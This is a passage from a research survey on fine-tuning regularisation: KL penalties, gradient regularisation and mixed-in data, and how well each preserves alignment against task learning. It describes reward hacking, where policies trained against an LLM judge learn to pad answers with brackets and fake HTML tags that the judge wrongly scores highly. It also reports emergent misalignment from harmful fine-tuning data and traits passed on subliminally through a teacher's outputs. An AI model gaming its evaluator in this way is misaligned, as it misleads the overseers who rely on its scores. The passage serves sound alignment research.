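When the reward came from the rule, the KL penalty lowered the small model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. When the reward came from the judge, the larger model improved by 18 points with the penalty and collapsed without it. Models trained without the penalty learned to add large numbers of brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the judge wrongly gave these outputs high scores.

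The 0.5B results are averages of three runs, but each 1.5B result comes from a single run. For the 0.5B model with the judge, the KL penalty's lead of 3.5 points is within the variation between runs. The comparison also doesn't show how much early stopping would have helped. In the 0.5B run without regularisation, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores stayed high, as Gao and colleagues would have predicted.

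### Gradient regularisation as an alternative

A KL penalty reduces hacking by keeping the policy close to the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues instead try to keep it away from regions where the reward changes abruptly. Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer 1 point, but gives the same answer 5 points when it has extra brackets. The brackets don't change the answer's meaning, so at least one of the scores must be wrong. Near such a jump, a small change in the policy's weights can raise the reward sharply, which makes the gradient large.

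Gradient regularisation therefore maximises

reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

where γ sets the strength. A route on which the reward climbs ten times as steeply incurs 100 times the penalty. To avoid computing second derivatives, the code finds the gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it and finds the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows which way to adjust the update.

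The method needs no anchor and adds little computation. In a test on harder mathematics problems, it lengthened the weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step.

Gradient regularisation also helped when the reward was a rule. On those harder problems, a 1.5B model reached 57.6% accuracy with it and 54.8% without any. Without it, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after the first 250 steps, while accuracy on the easiest kept rising. The model was raising its average reward by improving on problems it could already solve. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest questions rose to 16.2%.

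Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in RLHF too. In the AlpacaFarm experiments described earlier, its win rate was 1.6 points higher for the two smaller models and 6.4 points higher for the largest. Its lead was larger when the reward model was less accurate. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better.

The theory behind the method assumes that similar answers deserve similar rewards, which is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can ruin a solution. It also assumes a continuous space of answers, but language models choose between discrete tokens. A reward can also be wrong over a broad, smooth region, and the method might then steer the policy into that region. Ackermann and colleagues didn't see this happen but warn that it could.

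Nothing in this objective keeps the policy near an earlier model. The experiments measured mathematics and general answer quality, so they don't show whether the policy would keep refusals or other behaviour it learned earlier. A developer who replaced the KL penalty with gradient regularisation would have to test for that separately.

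## How much alignment does anchoring save, and what does it cost?

Scores in mathematics or summarisation don't show whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, tells the truth or accepts correction. Elcock and colleagues measured these and other aspects of alignment before and after training on a new task. Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a penalty can stop harmful behaviour from spreading beyond the training task. Both groups tried a KL penalty at several strengths, which gives a rough idea of how much alignment it can preserve. The drawbacks are harder to establish because studies often leave some of them out.

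### Fifteen aspects of alignment

Elcock and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using either SFT on reference solutions or RLVR (GRPO with a program that checked the answers). They measured 15 aspects of alignment, including jailbreak resistance, truthfulness, sycophancy, stereotyping and power-seeking. Averaged over all models and aspects, scores changed by 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 points after RLVR.

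After SFT, individual changes varied widely around the averages, from −26 to +18.4 points, and about as many were beneficial as harmful. The researchers counted a score as unchanged only if they could statistically rule out a shift of more than 5 points. By that standard, 32 of the 60 scores were unchanged after SFT and 47 after RLVR. Only three scores clearly shifted after RLVR, all in Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted more jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated much more.

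The gap between SFT and RLVR doesn't isolate the effect of an anchor, because the GRPO runs not only included a KL penalty (β = 0.005) but also trained on the model's own answers, with a lower learning rate and about half as many steps. The two 3B models provide a better test, since the researchers also trained them using SFT with a KL penalty. The table covers 112 scores at each penalty strength.

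| β | Average drift (points) | Clearly shifted | Unchanged | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the drift, but it may not have halved the harm, because it also undid beneficial changes. Suppose SFT makes a model 6 points more truthful and 6 points worse at refusing harmful requests. A penalty that halves both changes cuts the average drift from 6 points to 3, but it also removes half the gain in truthfulness.

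Elcock and colleagues don't report how well the penalised models learned mathematics or programming, so we don't know how much learning was lost in exchange for the lower drift. A model that learned half as much might also have drifted half as much. Stopping training early probably wouldn't have been enough to avoid the drift, though, because much of it came early. Qwen2.5 3B had lost 7.4 points on instruction-following by the first checkpoint they tested, and 11.8 by the end of its mathematics training. They ran each setting only once.

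### Harmful requests after RLVR

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* found an even larger gap between SFT and RLVR on five sets of harmful requests. On average, harmful answers became 24.8 percentage points more common after SFT and 3.2 points less common after RLVR. But the SFT models were public models that other teams had trained on different data, and they had also learned far more. The table compares models built on Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, using the largest set of harmful requests (BeaverTails) and a hard mathematics competition (AIME 2024).

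| Model | Harmful answers (%) | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 13.3 |
| RLVR | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5 | 60.0 |
| SFT (s1.1) | 50.3 | 53.3 |

RLVR did less damage here, but it improved mathematics by only 3.4 points, compared with 40 or more for SFT. Its rate of harmful answers still rose by 5.8 points on this set, though it changed little on the other four. The average fall in that rate across all the RLVR models came largely from a base model specialised in mathematics, which had given harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails requests before training.

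The paper also proves a result about the best policy under a KL penalty. For a given prompt, the change in the share of safe answers is

covariance of safety and w / average of w, where w = exp( reward / β )

with both quantities computed over the anchor's answers. If correct answers are neither more nor less likely to be safe than wrong ones, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This holds at any β, so it doesn't show that a stronger penalty protects safety. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas training on mathematics can change answers to harmful requests through the shared weights.

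When safety and correctness are related, the paper gives a worst-case limit on the change in safety, which is the square root of another divergence (χ²) between the best policy and the anchor. This limit is loose when the penalty is weak, and the paper's runs used a β of 0.0001 or 0.001. At those values, the best policy almost always answers correctly, so if the anchor solves a problem 80% of the time, the limit allows a 50-point change in safety. If the anchor solves it half the time or less, the limit allows any change.

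### Stopping bad advice from spreading

Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets: insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. They asked the model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent.

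They compared the KL and LDIFS penalties with three other approaches. One adds a "persona vector" for evil behaviour to the model's activations during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and drops the instruction afterwards. The third approach adds ordinary helpful answers to the data, equal in number to 5% of the original examples. The table gives percentages after training on legal advice.

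| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| Plain SFT | 25.29 | 22.67 | 22.73 |
| KL penalty | 2.21 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
| LDIFS | 26.75 | 19.92 | 22.03 |
| Persona vector | 1.00 | 5.67 | 3.93 |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.46 | 13.63 | 18.07 |
| Random helpful answers | 2.33 | 19.97 | 21.20 |
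| Selected helpful answers | 0.79 | 15.02 | 21.73 |

The model's task was to give bad legal advice, so the last column measures how well it learned that task. A developer wouldn't normally want a model to learn this, but the measure shows whether a method confines a change to the task or prevents it altogether. The KL penalty cut misalignment on general questions by 91% and learning of the task by 62%. It also kept the model more coherent than any other method did. LDIFS had almost no effect.

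The KL results were similar for the other three datasets and for a 32B model, whose misalignment after legal training fell from 40.83% to 5.83%.

Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks. In one, with a single setting per method, they gave arithmetic symbols new meanings. If + means multiply and × means add, then

(4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 = 8

Plain SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of this task. With a KL penalty (β = 0.1), accuracy was 0% to 1%, the same as before training. On ordinary arithmetic, however, accuracy was higher with the penalty (48.2%) than with plain SFT (37.0%).

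The penalty didn't prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from zero to 41.6% with plain SFT and 44.6% with the penalty. Each answer is a passage from a text given to the model, so the original model may already have assigned the right words a fairly high probability. In contrast, it would assign almost all of its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2. Kaczér and colleagues don't establish how often a KL penalty would interfere with real tasks.

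### Helpful answers mixed into the data

Mixing in helpful answers gave the best overall results in these tests. Even a random 5% prevented most of the misalignment without much effect on task learning. Choosing the answers carefully worked better still for the 7B model. For each candidate answer, Kaczér and colleagues calculated

( loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model ) / loss under the aligned model

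plus a small constant in the denominator for stability. The misaligned models had trained on the other harmful datasets, never the one under test. If an answer has an average loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, its score is 0.5. High-scoring answers are those that a misaligned model would be much less likely to give. Many turned out to be refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the final version of the method leaves refusals out.

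For the 32B model, selection made less difference. With 5% added data, misalignment averaged 4.5% across the four datasets with selected answers and 5.2% with random ones. With 50% added data, it was below 0.5% on every dataset with selected answers.

These results don't show that training on examples is better than a KL penalty, because the methods differed in their prompts as well as their losses. The KL penalty was computed on the harmful training text, while the mixed-in answers covered a wide range of ordinary requests. Azarbal and colleagues computed a KL penalty on separate alignment examples and found that it worked better than mixing those examples into the data.

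In one variant of mixing in data, the original model writes the answers to the ordinary requests. This is close to a KL penalty on separate prompts, because training on an anchor's own answers has the same average gradient as a forward KL penalty. With 5% of such data, the 32B model gave misaligned answers to 3.75% of general questions after legal training. Its answers were incoherent 1.67% of the time, compared with 9.17% after plain SFT, and it learned the legal task almost as well. Much of the advantage of mixing in data could therefore come from the choice of prompts.

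### Traits hidden in a teacher's answers

Fine-tuning can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some preference, such as a love of owls, writes lists of numbers. A student that started from the same model as the teacher trains on the numbers and comes to prefer owls too, even when every mention of owls has been removed from the data.

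Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to block such traits with a forward KL penalty towards the original model. They kept β at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then lowered it steadily to zero. They tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using teachers with various favourite animals. When students learned from number lists, the average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. When they learned from worked maths solutions, it rose by 3.32 points without the penalty and 0.85 with it.

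The students learned mathematics almost as well with the penalty, gaining 22.2 points on average compared with 23.0 without it. The difference varied by model. Llama 3 8B gained 7.3 points less with the penalty, while Gemma 3 4B gained slightly more. The amount of protection also varied. In the most extreme case, Gemma's probability of naming the wolf rose from 3% to 57% without the penalty and still reached 23% with it.

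A second experiment used a visible trait. A teacher solved math problems in French, and the researchers tested whether a small Qwen model would then answer English questions in French. They compared several schedules for the penalty, all with the same maximum β.

| Penalty | Answers in French (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| None | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| First pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
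| First pass, then fading out | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| Last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |
| Throughout | 4.3 | 38.2 |

Applying the penalty only during the first pass prevented nearly all of the French answers and lowered the mathematics score by 2.7 points. Keeping it throughout training lowered the score by 20.9 points and prevented few additional French answers. Yanagisawa and colleagues conclude that penalties work best early in training, but don't know why the effect lasts after the penalty is removed.

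The comparison is partly unfair to late penalties. The French column is an average over all of training, so the figure for the last-pass penalty includes two passes with no penalty and doesn't show how often the final model answered in French. That model's low accuracy is still evidence against a late penalty, because accuracy was measured at the end of training.

The researchers also tried to pass on misalignment this way but couldn't do so reliably, so they have no results on whether the penalty would block it.

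### Slower learning, blocked learning and preserved faults

A lower task score after training with a penalty can mean that the model needed more time. This seems to have happened in the French experiment, where accuracy nearly caught up once the penalty was gone. Such a delay, like ProCon's extra passes through the data, adds computing time but doesn't limit what the model can eventually learn.

A penalty on the task's own prompts can also limit how much a model learns, however long training lasts. In the earlier SFT example with β = 0.1, the policy could learn to give the new answer at most 99.6% of the time, because the anchor already gave it 1% of the time. That maximum falls to 89% if the anchor gives the answer once in 10,000 tries, and to 69% if it does so once in a million. This limit may partly explain what happened with the redefined arithmetic symbols, but probably not fully, because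 a problem with three steps, each with a one-in-a-million answer under the anchor, would still come out right about a third of the time. The model may also have needed longer training.

When a KL penalty lowers a model's final accuracy, it can be hard to tell whether the penalty slowed learning or blocked it. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3B model on grade-school mathematics using GRPO, for one pass through 1,000 problems. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, and ended at 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3% with a β of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. A correct answer could earn 3.5 points more reward than a wrong one. By the closed-form solution, that should be enough to raise accuracy from 66% to about 98% even at β = 1. This suggests that the penalty slowed learning, but GRPO rescales rewards, so the formula is only a rough guide. Continuing the runs until accuracy stopped changing would show whether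 the penalty had slowed learning or blocked it.

The task score doesn't show faults that anchoring preserves. When the KL penalty reversed improvements in Elcock and colleagues' models, it worked as the loss specified, so neither longer training nor a better estimate of KL would solve the problem. Developers can instead choose a better anchor, restrict the penalty to prompts where they want the old behaviour, or use a one-sided penalty like BLOCK-EM's.

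### Why one penalty strength can't rank the spaces

In the table of legal results, the KL penalty prevents most of the misalignment and LDIFS prevents none. But LDIFS didn't reduce task learning either, so its penalty may have been too weak to have an effect. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that output probabilities are a better place to measure distance than activations.

Kaczér and colleagues tried β values from 0.01 to 1 for both the KL and LDIFS penalties. On legal advice, the KL penalty had almost no effect at 0.01 and allowed almost no learning at 1. The LDIFS results barely changed over the same range, so the experiment never reached a strength at which that penalty had a clear effect. BLOCK-EM, which, like LDIFS, penalises activations, worked well with a β of 13,000.

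The numbers aren't comparable because the distances have different units. Doubling every activation in both models would quadruple their squared distance, but could leave their outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights were halved. The penalty also depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared differences. Each residual vector in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so averaging makes the penalty 3,584 times weaker at the same β.

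Comparing misalignment rates can mislead when one method learned more of the task than another. On legal advice, the persona vector left 1.00% of general answers misaligned and the KL penalty left 2.21%, but the model with the persona vector learned less than half as much of the task as the model with the KL penalty. A weaker persona vector allowed about as much learning as the KL penalty and left 3.38% misaligned, so the persona vector has no advantage here at equal learning. A second result for the same KL setting was 2.96%, so the remaining difference between the two methods is small.

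### Comparing penalties at equal task performance

The table below uses published results to roughly compare the methods at similar levels of task learning. Each figure is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions. For the KL penalty, the table uses the largest β at which the 7B model kept at least 90% of the task learning it had with plain SFT. This β was 0.03 for code and medical advice and 0.01 for legal and security advice. The other methods met the 90% standard at the settings shown.

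| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| LDIFS, β = 1 | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| KL penalty | 0.5 | 23.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Random helpful answers, 5% | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Selected helpful answers, 5% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

This weaker KL penalty seems much less effective than the one at β = 0.1. It still prevented most of the misalignment from insecure code and about half of that from medical advice, but little from legal or security advice. It also kept the models more coherent. After legal training, 10.3% of general answers were incoherent with this penalty, compared with 22.7% for plain SFT and 15.0% with the selected answers.

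Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the researchers chose their settings using the same questions they report results on. LDIFS still needs to be tested with much larger values of β.

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) gives another reason to match task performance. It reports that, under fixed training conditions, models lose general ability along a shared curve as they learn a narrow task, and that many methods for stabilising training mainly change how fast a model moves along that curve. A penalised model can therefore look safer after 1,000 steps only because it has learned less of the task. Gao and colleagues found something similar in RLHF, where a KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

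A fair comparison would therefore start every run from the same model and train on the same task data. All penalties would use the same prompts, except plain weight penalties, which need none. For every penalty, β would range from a value that changes nothing to one that nearly stops learning. The researchers would save checkpoints and plot task score against each measure of alignment. They would also include plain SFT, stopped at different points and run at lower learning rates. A penalty is worth using only if it preserves more alignment than those SFT runs at the same task score.

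Yanagisawa and colleagues came closest to this. They tried six constant values of β, from 0.0001 to 10, and plotted mathematics accuracy against the strength of the unwanted trait. As they weakened the penalty, accuracy recovered before the trait returned, so a moderate β kept most of the learning and blocked much of the trait. Early schedules did better than any constant β, while stopping early without a penalty didn't prevent the trait. But the only other restrictions they tried were rewording the prompts and freezing some layers, so the plot doesn't compare spaces.

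The researchers should also report gains and losses in alignment scores separately, because an average of absolute changes doesn't show whether a penalty prevented damage or just prevented change. Several runs per setting would help too, because good methods often differ by only a point or two. The researchers should choose β on one set of questions and report results on another. Otherwise, a method with more settings to try has more chances to look good by luck.
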